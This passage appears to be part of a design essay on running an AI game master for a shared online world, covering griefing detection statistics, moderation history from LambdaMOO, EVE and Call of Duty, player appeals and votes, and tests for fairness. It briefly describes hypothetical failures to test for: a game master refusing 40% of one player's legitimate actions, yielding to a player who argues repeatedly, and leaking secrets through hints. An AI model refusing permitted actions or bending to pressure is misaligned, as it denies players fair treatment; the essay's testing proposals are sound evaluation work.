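Koster wrote in 1998 that people who want power over others will use words if they can't use combat, as in the 1993 assault in LambdaMOO, a text-only world. Ben can also get the game master to write the words for him.

One defence is to treat anything a player hires or persuades a non-player character to do as that player's own act. If Ben can't stab Finn in the capital, he can't hire an assassin to do it either. This closes a loophole equivalent to healing somebody else's monster, provided the world state records who started each plot.

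This rule doesn't stop the rumour, because rumours are legal, so the operator's code also has to add up events over time. A single rumour is part of the story, but 12 plots in a month against the same baker, from which Ben gains nothing, look like griefing. A rival baker who did the same to win Finn's customers would look greedy instead, by Foo and Koivisto's distinction. The pattern isn't proof of griefing, because Ana might spend a fortune to ruin the spymaster who murdered her character's brother and gain only revenge. Ben could also split the plots among three friends, so the code should count losses by victim as well as by attacker.

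The AI has to rule on each plot before the harm happens, which gives it a large advantage over the staff of Ultima Online, who often heard about an attack only after it was over. It can ask Ben what his character hopes to achieve, or have the gossip demand a price that makes the scheme unattractive. It can also give Finn a way to fight back, such as a customer who knows who is paying for the rumours. Finn may then even enjoy the feud.

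To find out, the game master should privately ask Finn whether he wants more or less trouble for his bakery. It should ask all players similar questions from time to time, because otherwise Finn would learn from the question that somebody is plotting against him. The developers of the AI game masters described earlier have published no results on griefing, so an operator would have to test all of this.

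### Most alarms are false

An AI that reads every action could also flag the ones that look like griefing. Suppose 200 players take 50 actions each in an evening, and 1% of those 10,000 actions are griefing. If the AI catches 90% of the griefing and wrongly flags 5% of the other actions, it will flag 90 griefing actions and 495 innocent ones.

| | Griefing | Not griefing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
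| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. If $b$ is the share of actions that are griefing, $d$ the share of griefing that the detector catches and $f$ the share of innocent actions that it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

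If punishment were automatic, the operator would punish innocent actions more than five times as often as real griefing. Even if the detector caught every griefer, only 17% of its flags would be right. Reducing false alarms would help far more. Half the flags would be right if the detector flagged only about 0.9% of innocent actions, and 95% would be right if it flagged only about one in 2,100.

A three-strikes rule doesn't solve the problem. An innocent player who takes 50 actions in an evening gets 2.5 false flags on average. If the errors fall at random, about 46% of such players will get three or more.

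Flag totals are more useful when a few players do most of the griefing. If four players commit all 100 offences, 25 each, they will get about 24 flags apiece, while almost nobody else gets ten. But false flags aren't spread randomly among players. Eli forges letters and plots betrayals within the rules, so he will get many more of them than a player who bakes bread, and his total may look just like a griefer's.

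The calculation also assumes that people agree on which 100 actions are griefing. *Towards an Exploratory Visual Analytics System for Griefer Identification in MOBA Games* (2023) reports that team battle games such as League of Legends have no standard criterion for griefing, and that detection relies heavily on experts' judgment. The paper presents a tool, GrieferLens, that lays out the events of a match so that a person can identify and label the griefers. In a persistent world, that person might need to review a month of events.

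A flag should therefore lead only to steps that would do very little harm to an innocent player, such as a question about the character's aims or a short delay before the rumour spreads. A person should read the record before the operator imposes a lasting penalty. At two minutes per flag, 585 flags would take more than 19 hours to review, so staff should start with the players who have the most flags and the victims who have lost the most.

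### Results from Call of Duty

In 2023, Activision began using an AI program called ToxMod to analyse voice chat in its shooting game Call of Duty. ToxMod picks out likely violations and sends them to Activision for review, so that the company can discard false alarms, according to *Case Study* by Modulate, the program's maker.

Windows Central's *Activision releases a disruptive behavior progress report* (2024) reported that players' exposure to toxic voice chat fell by 43% in one edition of the game. Activision also found that 80% of players who received a warning or a temporary chat ban did not offend again. Activision's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) adds that repeat offences had fallen by more than 43% in Black Ops 6 and by 38% in Warzone since December 2024.

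These are all company figures. The 80% doesn't show how many players would have stopped without a warning, and it may include some who learned to avoid detection. Activision also counted 46% fewer mentions of disruptive play on social media in early 2025 than in the previous five months, but the earlier period included the launch of Black Ops 6, when people had more reason to post about the game.

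Even so, the figures give some reason to think that mild penalties work, though less reason to think that a program could detect griefing in a story. A program can often recognise abuse in voice chat from the words alone, but Ben says nothing abusive to the gossip.

NYU Stern's *Hearing the Problem* (2025) reports that many publishers have been slow to monitor voice chat, citing players' privacy and technical difficulty. An AI game master has to read players' actions anyway, so checking those actions for griefing raises fewer new privacy problems than scanning players' private messages.

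### Responses, from mildest to most severe

In a tabletop game, the host can stop inviting a player who keeps burning down the town. Zen of Design (2011) points out that designers of public worlds need other solutions. The table gives one possible order for Ben and Finn.

| Response | Example | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | The gossip turns Ben down but offers to smear a corrupt judge | In the story |
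| Restore | Finn gets back his stock and his good name | Both |
| Separate | Ben's plots can no longer affect Finn | Outside the story |
| Warn | A private message names the offence and the next penalty | Outside the story |
| Restrict | Ben can't hire non-player characters for a month | Outside the story |
| Exclude | Ben loses his account | Outside the story |

The game master can redirect Ben as soon as it suspects him, because doing so does little harm if he is innocent. The responses below redirection in the table need better evidence. A threat against a real person should go straight to staff, who can exclude the player at once.

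The game master should deal with a wrong outside the fiction when it is between players rather than characters. If Dara's thief robs a castle whose owner accepted that risk, the owner's guards can throw her in a dungeon. But if Ben is hounding Finn, a dungeon gives Ben another scene to enjoy. Koster quotes a log from an older online world in which somebody tells a group of would-be killers that many people probably despise them. One answers, "that is the best part about it!!!" Red names and wanted posters may well have pleased such players by giving them an audience, which a private message does not do.

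**Restoring losses** is easy for software, but doing so doesn't always undo the harm. In PC Gamer's *Pioneering MMO designer details the hard lessons learned about griefing, skinning pets*, the producer Richard Vogel recalls that a player in Ultima Online killed an eight-year-old girl's pet and handed her the meat. The staff gave her a new pet, but she was still devastated. The game master should therefore give Finn an explanation when it restores his flour. According to Kotaku, EVE's staff planned that when beginners lost their first ship, a game master would explain what happened and perhaps replace the ship once.

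The operator should return what Finn lost without rolling back the world. If Ben has sold Finn's silver to a merchant who knew nothing about the plot, the merchant keeps it and Finn gets silver of the same value. The operator should take the proceeds from Ben. Otherwise, Ben could have a friend pose as the victim and split the proceeds with him. The priest can also withdraw his denunciation in public, because the townspeople still believe it and a private note to Finn wouldn't change that.

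**Separating players** should not harm the victim. If Finn has to close the bakery and move to another region, Ben has won. The game master can instead refuse any plot by Ben that is aimed at Finn, including plots that Ben hires someone else to carry out. It must also refuse Finn's plots against Ben, so that Finn can't rob Ben while protected from retaliation. A player should not be able to invoke this protection halfway through a fair fight to avoid losing. The protection will never be complete in a shared world, because Ben can still burn the bridge that Finn's flour carts use.

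**Warnings** should come before heavier penalties in most cases. CCP describes its approach to real-life threats as zero tolerance, but a reply in its forum thread *Policy Update*, apparently from staff, says the company uses warnings far more often than bans. According to the reply, the company looks at context, intent and previous history, and aims to guide people rather than punish them. A good warning to Ben would list the 12 plots, say which rule they broke and explain what will happen if he starts another. If he really thought he was being funny, the warning may be enough.

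**Restrictions** take away the power a player has misused. Koster realised months after leaving Ultima Online that players might have managed to police the game if they could have taken away a killer's ability to kill. An AI game master can impose narrower restrictions. Ben could still explore, trade and fight monsters, but nobody in the game world would accept his money to harm another player.

**Exclusion** is the hardest response to enforce. Koster compared punishing a character to jailing an empty shell, because the player can come back as someone else. Ben could open a new account the same evening he was banned. To make that less useful, the operator can stop new accounts from hiring agents against other players until they have played peacefully for several weeks. Ben would have to wait again after every ban, and real newcomers would hardly miss the power.

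## Giving players a say and a right of appeal

Players need someone to appeal to when they think a decision, such as a ban, was wrong. They also need a way to change rules they think are ruining the game, such as a tax on caravans. No operator has published results on appeals against an AI game master, so the evidence comes from online worlds run by people. The fullest record comes from LambdaMOO, whose administrators gave up their power over the players and took it back three and a half years later.

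### LambdaMOO's administrators withdraw

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, opened LambdaMOO in October 1990. It is a text-only world in the form of a large house, where players can add rooms and program their own objects. Curtis and a few other administrators, known as wizards, ran the software and settled quarrels. In December 1992, tired of the quarrels, Curtis announced that the wizards would act only as technicians. The players would have to govern themselves, but they had no procedure for making decisions.

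Less than four months later, a player called Mr. Bungle attacked several others in the house's living room, as Julian Dibbell recounted in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). Mr. Bungle used a program that printed actions under other people's names to make their characters appear to perform violent sexual acts. After somebody threw him out of the room, he continued from another until a veteran player locked him up with a special tool. Months later, one victim told Dibbell that she had been in tears as she wrote her public complaint.

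She asked for Mr. Bungle's permanent removal, which only a wizard could carry out, and as many as 50 players supported her. But the wizards had promised to act only on the community's instructions, and nobody knew what would count as one. Some players argued that the community couldn't punish him because no rule forbade what he had done. Others wanted the wizards back in charge. Still others told victims to use the command that hides another player's text, though everyone else in the room could still have read it.

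About 30 people met on 1 April 1993 to settle the matter. Mr. Bungle joined them and described the attack as a sort of psychological experiment. After nearly three hours, the meeting ended without a decision. A wizard called JoeFeedback, who had been listening, deleted Mr. Bungle's account shortly afterwards on his own authority, but Mr. Bungle soon returned under another name.

The wizards had withdrawn so that they would no longer rule over the players, and as a result one wizard imposed the game's heaviest penalty alone. An operator that tells its players "the AI decides, and we don't interfere" makes the same promise. Eventually something will happen that its staff can't ignore, and they will have to improvise too.

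### Petitions, ballots and arbitrators

Curtis had been away during the affair. On his return he built a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. Jennifer Mnookin's chapter in Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy Cyberstates and Pirate Utopias* sets out how it worked:

1. A player wrote a petition, and a mailing list opened for debate.
2. After ten signatures, the author could submit it to a wizard. The wizard checked that the subject was suitable, that the text was precise enough to carry out, and that the change was technically possible, safe for the system and probably legal. Disliking the idea was not a ground for refusal.
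3. The petition then needed more signatures, equal to 5% of the average number of votes in past ballots.
4. Players voted for two weeks, and the proposal passed if at least twice as many voted for it as against it.

Players could change their votes until voting closed, and nobody saw the count before then, which made tactical voting harder. By February 1996 they had passed 44 ballots. One let experienced players eject a misbehaving guest for an hour.

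The players also used petitions to set up a system of arbitration. Anyone who had suffered an actual injury could bring a case against another player. The two sides agreed on a volunteer arbitrator, or got one at random. The arbitrator could order almost anything inside the world, including a player's permanent removal, but the other arbitrators could vote to overturn the decision.

This sometimes worked well. A player called lucifuge2 kept moving other people's characters to places such as "Hell" without their permission. The arbitrator first proposed revealing information about where he was connecting from. After a public discussion, the arbitrator instead restricted him to basic communication for two months, using a new status modelled on day care time-outs.

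But arbitrators couldn't make rules, and their decisions set no binding precedents. In one case, a player named Yib kept the list of places where the world's aircraft could land, and refused to add Margeaux's helipad, which was made of Swiss cheese. Margeaux argued that the list had become a public service. They compromised, so nobody settled whether a player who creates a popular object has to run it fairly, and the next such dispute would have to start from the beginning. Searchable precedents would help an AI game master, if somebody has the authority to say which precedent is right.

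### Why the wizards came back

The two-thirds requirement kept the arbitration system in place even after most people had stopped liking it. One camp wanted firmer laws, and another thought that laws had no place in a game. A proposal for an elected court that could interpret the rules and review the wizards' actions won a majority but not two thirds. So did a ballot that recommended permanent removal for virtual rape, with 541 votes for and 379 against. The second camp's proposal to let players settle quarrels by hitting each other with virtual plastic bats lost by 345 to 376. Mnookin reports that nearly everyone criticised arbitration but nobody could replace it.

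Arbitration also proved easy to abuse. *help manners* (Stivale, 1997) describes a 1994 case against a player called SamIAm in which the mediator kept the accusers' names and the charges secret. One accuser also wrote to the administrator of SamIAm's work computer system, who made him give up all such worlds. SamIAm then received a six-month suspension without a chance to defend himself. Stivale was on friendly terms with SamIAm and opposed the accuser's politics, and a wizard later denied that the proceedings had been secret. But Stivale found no specific charges from the mediator in the record, although earlier cases had them.

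The following year, a character called Tchinek exploited a loophole. Arbitrators couldn't judge anyone they had previously been in a dispute with, so Tchinek filed a case against every arbitrator and then withdrew them all. Nobody was left to hear a case against Tchinek until the wizards changed the code. Two arbitrators then decided independently that the system needed repair and that Tchinek should go unpunished. One of them expected to take few more cases, because most people who brought disputes seemed to want harsh punishment.

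On 16 May 1996 the wizards took back the right to make social decisions. In the announcement, which Stivale reprints, they wrote that the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be", and that they could no longer bear being harassed whenever they crossed it. Petitions and arbitration would continue, but the wizards could now veto the results. The players approved this by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions, though one opponent suggested that it would happen whether or not they consented.

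Richard Bartle, who co-wrote the first MUD, argues in *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (2006) that the immediate cause of the failure was that the players couldn't agree on a form of government. The root cause, he says, was that their power was never real, because the wizards still had to choose what to implement. That fits the events of 1996. But the players did pass 44 ballots, so they could decide narrow questions even though they got stuck on how to govern themselves. Bartle also leaves out that abuse wore down the people who carried out the decisions, which the wizards describe in their own account.

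MediaMOO, a sister world for media researchers, gave its players a smaller role. In October 1993 its founder, Amy Bruckman, set up an elected council to advise her, mostly on whom to admit. The council also voted to exclude SamIAm because of the accusations in LambdaMOO, but Bruckman reversed this after a public discussion. By late summer 1994, the members had decided that the work took too much time for such a vaguely defined role, and dissolved the council. Players who help govern a game need to know which decisions are theirs to make.

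### A council, a jury and 5,000 small governments

EVE Online has had an elected player council since 2008. Its developer, CCP, created the Council of Stellar Management after players learned in 2007 that an employee had given valuable blueprints to his own side in the game. Members sign confidentiality agreements, hear about planned changes and meet the developers in Iceland, but they can only advise. About 11% of eligible accounts voted in the first election, and turnout stayed below 20% in the next few. Large alliances tell their members whom to support, so the council represents organised players better than solitary ones.

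The influence of CCP's player council is hard to measure. When players protested in 2011 over the prices of cosmetic items and the company's plans to sell more, CCP flew the council to Reykjavik for an emergency meeting, and CCP's chief executive later apologised. But players were also cancelling their subscriptions, which would have got the company's attention without a council.

In a world of 200 players, an 11% turnout is 22 people, so a party of five and a few friends could choose the whole council. Council members would also learn secrets useful in play. If Eli hears in confidence that the operator will soon open new land in the north, he may find it hard to ignore this when his character decides where to buy a farm. A small world can do without representatives and let everyone vote on the few things open to a decision.

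Riot Games tried juries in League of Legends. From 2011, experienced players could open a case in the Tribunal, read a reported player's chat log and match statistics, and vote to punish or pardon. Riot counted more than 47 million votes in the first year, and about half the cases ended in punishment. Riot took the Tribunal offline in 2014 and turned to automated penalties.

Brendan Maher reported in *Nature* in 2016 that when Riot told punished players only what kind of behaviour had got them into trouble, half of them avoided another punishment for the next three months. When Riot also sent them the chat log and the jury's judgement, 65% did. The Tribunal could take two weeks or more to deliver this feedback. Riot put the figure at 92% for a later automated system that responded soon after the match. These are company figures, and the last one covers a different period and perhaps different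 offences, but they suggest that an operator should explain penalties quickly and in detail.

Player juries would suit an AI game master less well. Most of the evidence in a dispute about a plot is other players' secrets, and in a world of 200 players, many jurors would know the accused or have a reason to want him gone. An operator with several worlds could draw jurors from a different one. Those jurors could judge an abusive message on its own, but would struggle to judge a month of rumours about a bakery.

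*Emergence of Integrated Institutions in a Large Population of Self-governing Communities*, a 2019 study by Seth Frey and Robert Sumner, compared about 5,000 Minecraft servers to see which ones kept players coming back. Anyone can run a server for this building game and install small programs that enforce rules, for example by protecting buildings or keeping a list of banned players. Large successful servers had more rules, covering a wider range of problems. They relied more on rules that give power to administrators and rules that control bad behaviour and the use of scarce computing resources.

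These are correlations, and a popular server may add rules because it is popular. The data also covered only rules written in software, so it would miss an administrator's habit of asking players before changing anything. But the study gives no reason to think a lasting community needs to run itself by vote. Together with LambdaMOO, it supports having an operator that keeps control and accepts clear limits on how it uses that control.

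A large world can also contain small governments. Bruckman (1994) argued that large communities inevitably become bureaucracies, and proposed clusters of small, affiliated ones instead. In a game, each town could set its own market taxes and decide who may build on the square. If Dara dislikes one town's taxes, she can trade in the next town without the other 199 players having to vote.

### Rights and gods

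The case for limits on the operator goes back to *Declaring the Rights of Players*, in which Koster (2000) asked whether the players of virtual worlds have rights. He was working in the industry, and remarked that any answer would be wrong for either his employers or his customers. His declaration, modelled on those of the eighteenth century, allows only punishments that a published code of conduct provides for. According to the preamble, writing the rights down lets players judge their grievances against an explicit list and compare one world's administration with another's.

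Companies have tried to adopt the idea. According to Koster's *GoPets and avatar rights* (2007), the head of GoPets, an online pet game, planned a document that included due process and player-run tribunals, and offered $5,000 for help drafting it. A year later, Koster's own company based the terms of service of Metaplace, its platform for building virtual worlds, on the declaration. Koster's *Declaring the Rights of Metaplace Users* lists rights to free speech, privacy, due process and ownership of what users make. Metaplace closed its worlds at the beginning of 2010, which also ended users' right to due process in them.

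Bartle thinks that developers are more like gods than governments. A government that forbids theft needs police, because it has to work within the laws of nature, whereas a developer can change the code so that picking up somebody else's sword is impossible. People can overthrow a government, and a government can give up its powers, but players can't overthrow whoever controls the code, and that person can always take back any power they give away. A developer who promises to obey the players is still deciding, every day, to keep the promise. In the online game A Tale in the Desert, players have a good deal of independence, but the developer openly keeps a veto.

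He also thinks this is how things should be, because a virtual world needs a coherent artistic vision. Players all believe they can design a world, but not all of them can do it well. If they elected their gods, a group of griefers could join, win the vote and wreck the world long before anyone could enforce the constitution.

Burke's *Play of State* (2004) argues the opposite, that developers do act as the state. One developer forbids players to sell their characters for real money and another permits it, and both claim the authority to decide what their societies may do. The metaphor matters because people expect a state to justify itself.

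Bartle is right that developers hold the power in their own worlds, as LambdaMOO's wizards found out. But players can still hold a developer to some commitments, because outside that world the company signs contracts that courts can enforce. Bartle acknowledges this when he puts real governments above developers. Koster accepts most of Bartle's facts. In *Horses and the user-governed world*, he says power is hard to hand over because somebody still has to fix the software, run the servers and pay for them. His declaration makes the most sense as a list of promises that only the people in control can keep.

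### When the god is a company's AI

An AI game master partly fills both roles. When it rules that a wall's bricks are rough enough to climb, it settles what is physically possible in the world, which in Bartle's scheme only a god can do. But it makes such rulings hundreds of times an evening in response to particular people, as a magistrate would. Ana needs the wall to be the same tomorrow, and she needs somebody to listen if the game master has overlooked her rope.

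Ana is better placed than a LambdaMOO player in one respect, because she can appeal to the operator, which has authority over the AI game master. In LambdaMOO, nobody stood above the wizards except Curtis, who was one of them. If the operator forbids its staff to play in the world, they will also have no characters there and no old quarrels with Ana. However, their employer would like to spend little on disputes.

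In 1996, the wizards rejected a suggestion for a "wizard machine" that would run any code with wizard powers and no human intervention. Their practical reason, which still holds, was that the world ran on a real computer at a real site, under real laws, and somebody would be responsible for what happened on it. A company that lets an AI game master delete accounts or rewrite the rules has built something close to that machine. The AI should be able to propose a rule or recommend a ban, but it should not have the software permissions to carry out either.

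The distinction between technical and social decisions is even weaker with an AI. Suppose players complain that the guards seem stupid, so an engineer adds a line to the game master's instructions telling it to make them more alert. The engineer meant to fix some dull dialogue, but the change also makes every thief in the world worse at stealing, and Dara, who spent four months training one, had no warning.

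Replacing the model can change much more. In *BL's Future?*, a message about his own game signed richard (1988), Bartle told players that the game's wizards set the atmosphere, so the world could be peaceful at one time and violent six months later. What ordinary players could get away with also changed. With an AI game master, one software update could cause such a change overnight without changing the map.

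### How far leaving protects players

The usual answer to a player with a grievance is that they can leave. Bartle calls the right to leave the only hard reason for developers to listen to players. *Phantoms Crashers and Harassers* (2020) cites a more hopeful version of this argument by David Post, who predicted in 2001 that platforms would compete on their rules. Users would pick the rules they liked, and their combined choices would largely shape the law of cyberspace.

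The option to leave best protects players who have the least to lose. Finn can leave in his first week and miss nothing. After two years he has a bakery, a good reputation and 30 friends who know him only as a baker. He can't take any of these to another world, so the operator could treat him much worse before he left. Competition therefore gives an operator much more reason to please newcomers than to be fair to the people who built the world.

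Leaving as a group is easier. Bartle notes that when the online game Uru closed, around 300 of its players moved to another virtual world, There, and built a copy of their old home. But they had to remake everything by hand, and they copied only the scenery.

An AI-run world could do better because so much of it is text. If the operator stores the world state as plain facts, 60 unhappy players could copy them and start their own world with another game master, keeping the bakery and the burned bridge as they were. The copy would have to leave out private material, such as Eli's letters and the characters of the 140 who stayed. The group would also need to find and pay for an AI model. Few would do this, but an operator that knows players can leave this way has a stronger reason to listen to them.

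At a minimum, each player should be able to download their character's history and everything they wrote, at any time and in a form that other software can read. The operator should promise this in its contract, along with several months' notice before closing the world.

From 1996, LambdaMOO's wizards offered a cruder form of exit by letting players petition to shut the whole world down, and a tied vote would have been enough. The petition reached a ballot in March 1997, and many players asked why people who were tired of LambdaMOO should be able to take it away from everybody else. The world survived, but an operator shouldn't repeat the offer. Players who want to go should have a good way to leave that doesn't let them close the world to those who stay.

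### A procedure for 200 players

The following procedure draws on these cases. No operator has tested it with an AI game master.

The operator should publish the game master's rules, including how it resolves contests and handles content limits. Plot secrets can stay hidden, but no player should lose a castle under a rule they couldn't have read. Each rule should show the date it last changed.

**Reasons.** A player can open the log entry for any ruling on their own character. The game master leaves out facts that the character couldn't know, and marks the gap unless that would give the secret away. The standard is higher for a penalty, so Ben sees every act that the operator holds against him and can answer before the penalty becomes permanent. SamIAm's case shows what happens when an accused player can't see the charges.

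Ben has two weeks to appeal. A second copy of the model may first correct clerical errors, such as a wrong skill number, but only a person can reject the appeal. That person should have had no part in the original decision or in configuring the game master, and should give written reasons within three days.

The reviewer's workload is manageable if appeals are rare. If each player makes ten risky attempts in an evening, the game master makes 2,000 rulings. If players appeal one ruling in 200, a reviewer has ten cases, which take two and a half hours at 15 minutes each. To keep the number down, each player can have two appeals open at a time. A complaint against a reviewer shouldn't automatically disqualify them, or somebody will repeat Tchinek's trick. The operator should keep reviewers' names private, given what harassment did to the wizards.

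While an appeal is open, the game continues, but irreversible results are postponed. If Ana appeals a ruling that her knight died in a fall, he lies unconscious until the reviewer decides. A ban for threatening a real person, however, stays in force during an appeal. If Ana wins her appeal against a ruling, she receives compensation for what she lost, but the game is not rolled back to an earlier state.

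**Votes on a defined list.** Players know in advance what they can decide.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Use of common land, length of a season, which region opens next | All players, by binding vote |
| Taxes and building rules in a town | The town's residents |
| Prices, weapons, difficulty of common actions | Operator, after hearing the players |
| Safety rules, age checks, privacy | Operator |
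| A penalty for a named player | Staff, with a right of appeal |
| What another player's character does | That character's player |

Players should not vote on penalties, because a popularity contest is a bad way to decide whether someone stays in the world. In 1994, LambdaMOO's players voted on whether to expel Sunny, who had been criticising the people in governing roles. The ballot failed, and the following year other players prepared one to preserve her character permanently.

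The operator should check a proposal before the vote, as the wizards did, because players will resent a veto much more after they have won the vote. Each vote is between the present rule and one alternative, which avoids the paradoxes that come with three or more options. A simple majority passes a change if at least 50 people vote, but the change lapses after three months unless a second vote confirms it. The second vote guards against rash decisions without letting a third of the voters block every reform. Each person has one vote, however many characters they play.

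**Notice before changes.** The operator should announce each change two weeks ahead, in plain words, and say whom it is likely to affect. This includes changes to the AI model and its instructions as well as to the game's rules. If guards are about to become more alert, Dara, who plays a thief, can finish her big theft first or start training her character in something else. In an emergency, such as players discovering a way to duplicate gold, the operator should fix the problem within the hour and tell everyone the next day what it changed.

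## Testing the game master before and after launch

Players can appeal only the mistakes they notice, and they may never notice a bias like the one against Eolande. So the operator also has to look for unfair treatment, starting before the first player joins.

### A test for each duty

The tests below run in a copy of the world, so they can't affect real players. The operator should publish the pass marks before it sees any results. An outside evaluator should write a third of the test cases and keep them secret, because a developer who knows every case can tune the game master to pass.

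| Duty | Test | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat characters alike | Submit 400 actions twice, changing only the character's sex or name | Pairs with different rulings | Most differences hurt the same group |
| Ignore speaking order | Submit 200 disputes twice, swapping who speaks first | Verdicts that change | More changes than when the order stays the same |
| Keep secrets | Run 300 turns with a secret and 300 without, while Ana probes | How often readers of Ana's text can tell which is which | Clearly more than half the time |
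| Respect lines | Set a line in week one and create chances to cross it in week eight | Breaches per 100 chances | Any breach |
| Resist pressure | One player asks once, another argues five times for the same action | Difference in success | The arguer succeeds more often |
| Understand everyone | Submit the same action in several kinds of English | Difference in success | One group of speakers fails more often |

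A language model can answer the same question differently, so a few pairs will differ even without bias. Suppose 18 of the 400 pairs differ, and the female character does worse in 14 and the male character in four. An unbiased game master would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. Verdicts can also change by chance in tests of speaking order. If 4% of verdicts change when the operator reruns disputes unchanged, and 15% when it swaps the speakers, then the order explains most of the changes.

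The test for secrets should catch subtle hints, such as a captain nodding too warmly at Eli, as well as outright disclosure. Readers see 100 pairs of Ana's transcripts and try to tell which one in each pair comes from a world where Eli is writing to the baron. By guessing, they would get about 50 right, and they would get 60 or more less than 3% of the time. Hints would raise the score. At the end, Eli should ask to reread his letters, because otherwise a game master that refuses to show them to anyone would pass.

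Tests of lines, the limits players set on content, need a long gap between setting a limit and testing it. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that a long campaign can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, and that summaries then lose early details. They also list over-compliance among the weaknesses of AI game masters, and the persistent arguer exploits this weakness. In that test, both players' characters need the same rope and the same wall, so that only the players' arguments differ. The game master should give weight to a new fact but not to the fifth repetition of an argument.

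The last row comes from a customer service study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which people attempted shopping tasks with an AI agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model may do better, but the test is easy to run with wording collected from real speakers.

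### How an average hides Eli

Suppose the party plays for a month under an old version of the game master and a month under a new one. Each player rates each month out of ten. Staff count the scenes where a player's decision visibly changed the world and how often the game master refused an action that the rules allow.

| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dara | Eli | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, old | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.8 on average |
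| Satisfaction, new | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 7.2 on average |
| Important scenes, old | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Important scenes, new | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Legitimate actions refused, old | 6 of 150 | 5 of 100 | 4 of 80 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 30 | 5% |
| Legitimate actions refused, new | 3 of 150 | 2 of 100 | 2 of 80 | 1 of 40 | 12 of 30 | 5% |

The new version looks better on the figures for the whole party, with satisfaction up and refusals unchanged. But the worst-off player's satisfaction has fallen from 6 to 1. The spread of spotlight (the largest share of important scenes minus the smallest) has grown from 10 percentage points to 35. The game master now refuses 40% of what Eli legitimately tries.

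If Eli quits, the party's average rises to 8.75, because he no longer answers the survey. The operator should keep counting a departed player's last score for the rest of the period.

In a world of 200 players, the average score of the lowest 20, together with how many of them were also in the lowest 20 the month before, is a better measure than the overall average or the single lowest score. If 199 players answer 8 and one is miserable, the overall average is still just under 8. The single lowest score isn't much help because somebody always has a bad month.

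The reversal rate is the share of appeals in which a reviewer overturns the game master. If players bring 60 appeals and win nine, the rate is 15%. A fall to 5% might mean that the rulings have improved or that reviewers have stopped reading carefully. To find out which, a second reviewer should re-examine some rejected appeals and some rulings that nobody appealed.

### Why ordinary A/B tests mislead

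Companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, in which each version goes to a random half of the users. This works if a user's results depend only on the version that user has, but in a shared world they also depend on the versions other players have.

An operator might test a new version of the game master on half of 200 players who share 800 important scenes a month. If the new version steers its players into more of those scenes, so that they have five each and the others have three, the test shows a gain of two scenes per player. But when the operator gives everyone the new version, each player has four scenes, as before the test, because there are still only 800 to share.

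The error can also hide a real benefit. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Amidst Dynamic Network Interference in Online Gaming Experiments*, studied a two-week test with 58,565 players of a Tencent team game. A whole team got the new feature if even one member was in the test group, so only 7.8% of the players never met it. The ordinary comparison put the feature's effect at 0.96 on the company's measure of engagement. After adjusting for how many games with the feature each player had joined, they estimated 2.11. Dropping the control players who had met the feature gave 5.27, because those left were the least active. Nobody knows the true effect, but the adjusted method was generally more accurate in simulations where the answer was known.

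*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the video platform Kuaishou tested one change to its sharing features in two ways at once. Sharing rose by 7.8% when the company assigned individual users at random, and by 26.6% when it randomly assigned whole clusters of people who interact. Facebook also runs tests by cluster, and *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes two with significant effects between users.

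Kuaishou had about 370 million users to divide into 73,340 clusters, but two hundred players who share a bridge and a market are one cluster, so they all have to get the same version of the game master. If the parties in a world rarely meet, the operator could check whether they affect each other before giving them different versions. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) offers a general procedure for this check.

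### How many players a fair comparison needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect a difference of 0.4 points in satisfaction, and players' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The effect size $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation, here 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give about 393 people per version. That assumes independent answers, but one good evening can raise all five scores in a party. The number therefore has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

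$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx 393, \qquad \text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of players in each group and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between groups. For a party, 0.2 is a reasonable guess for $\rho$. *Better organized care via care pathways* found overall values of about 0.20 and 0.24 when members of 144 hospital teams rated their own team's work. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. The table's value for whole worlds, 0.05, is an assumption.

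| Unit that gets one version | Players in it | $\rho$ | Design effect | Units per version | Players per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 1 | none | 1 | 393 | 393 |
| Party | 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 142 | 710 |
| World | 200 | 0.05 | 10.95 | 22 | 4,400 |

A fair test that assigns versions by world needs 44 worlds and 8,800 players. The operator would need only 12 worlds if $\rho$ were 0.01, but 162 if it were 0.2. An operator with a single world could give each version to 20 parties, but could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, even if the parties never affected each other.

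Zhu and Ontañón give another reason to collect more data. The same group can play the same game very differently the second time, and an adaptive system may amplify the difference. Alternating the versions week by week doesn't help much, because a bridge that burns down under one version is still gone when the other takes over.

A small operator can learn more by replaying the actions players attempted last week through both versions of the game master and comparing the rulings. Replayed rulings don't change the world, so one player's rulings can't affect another player. Replay can test single decisions, but not how a month of play feels.

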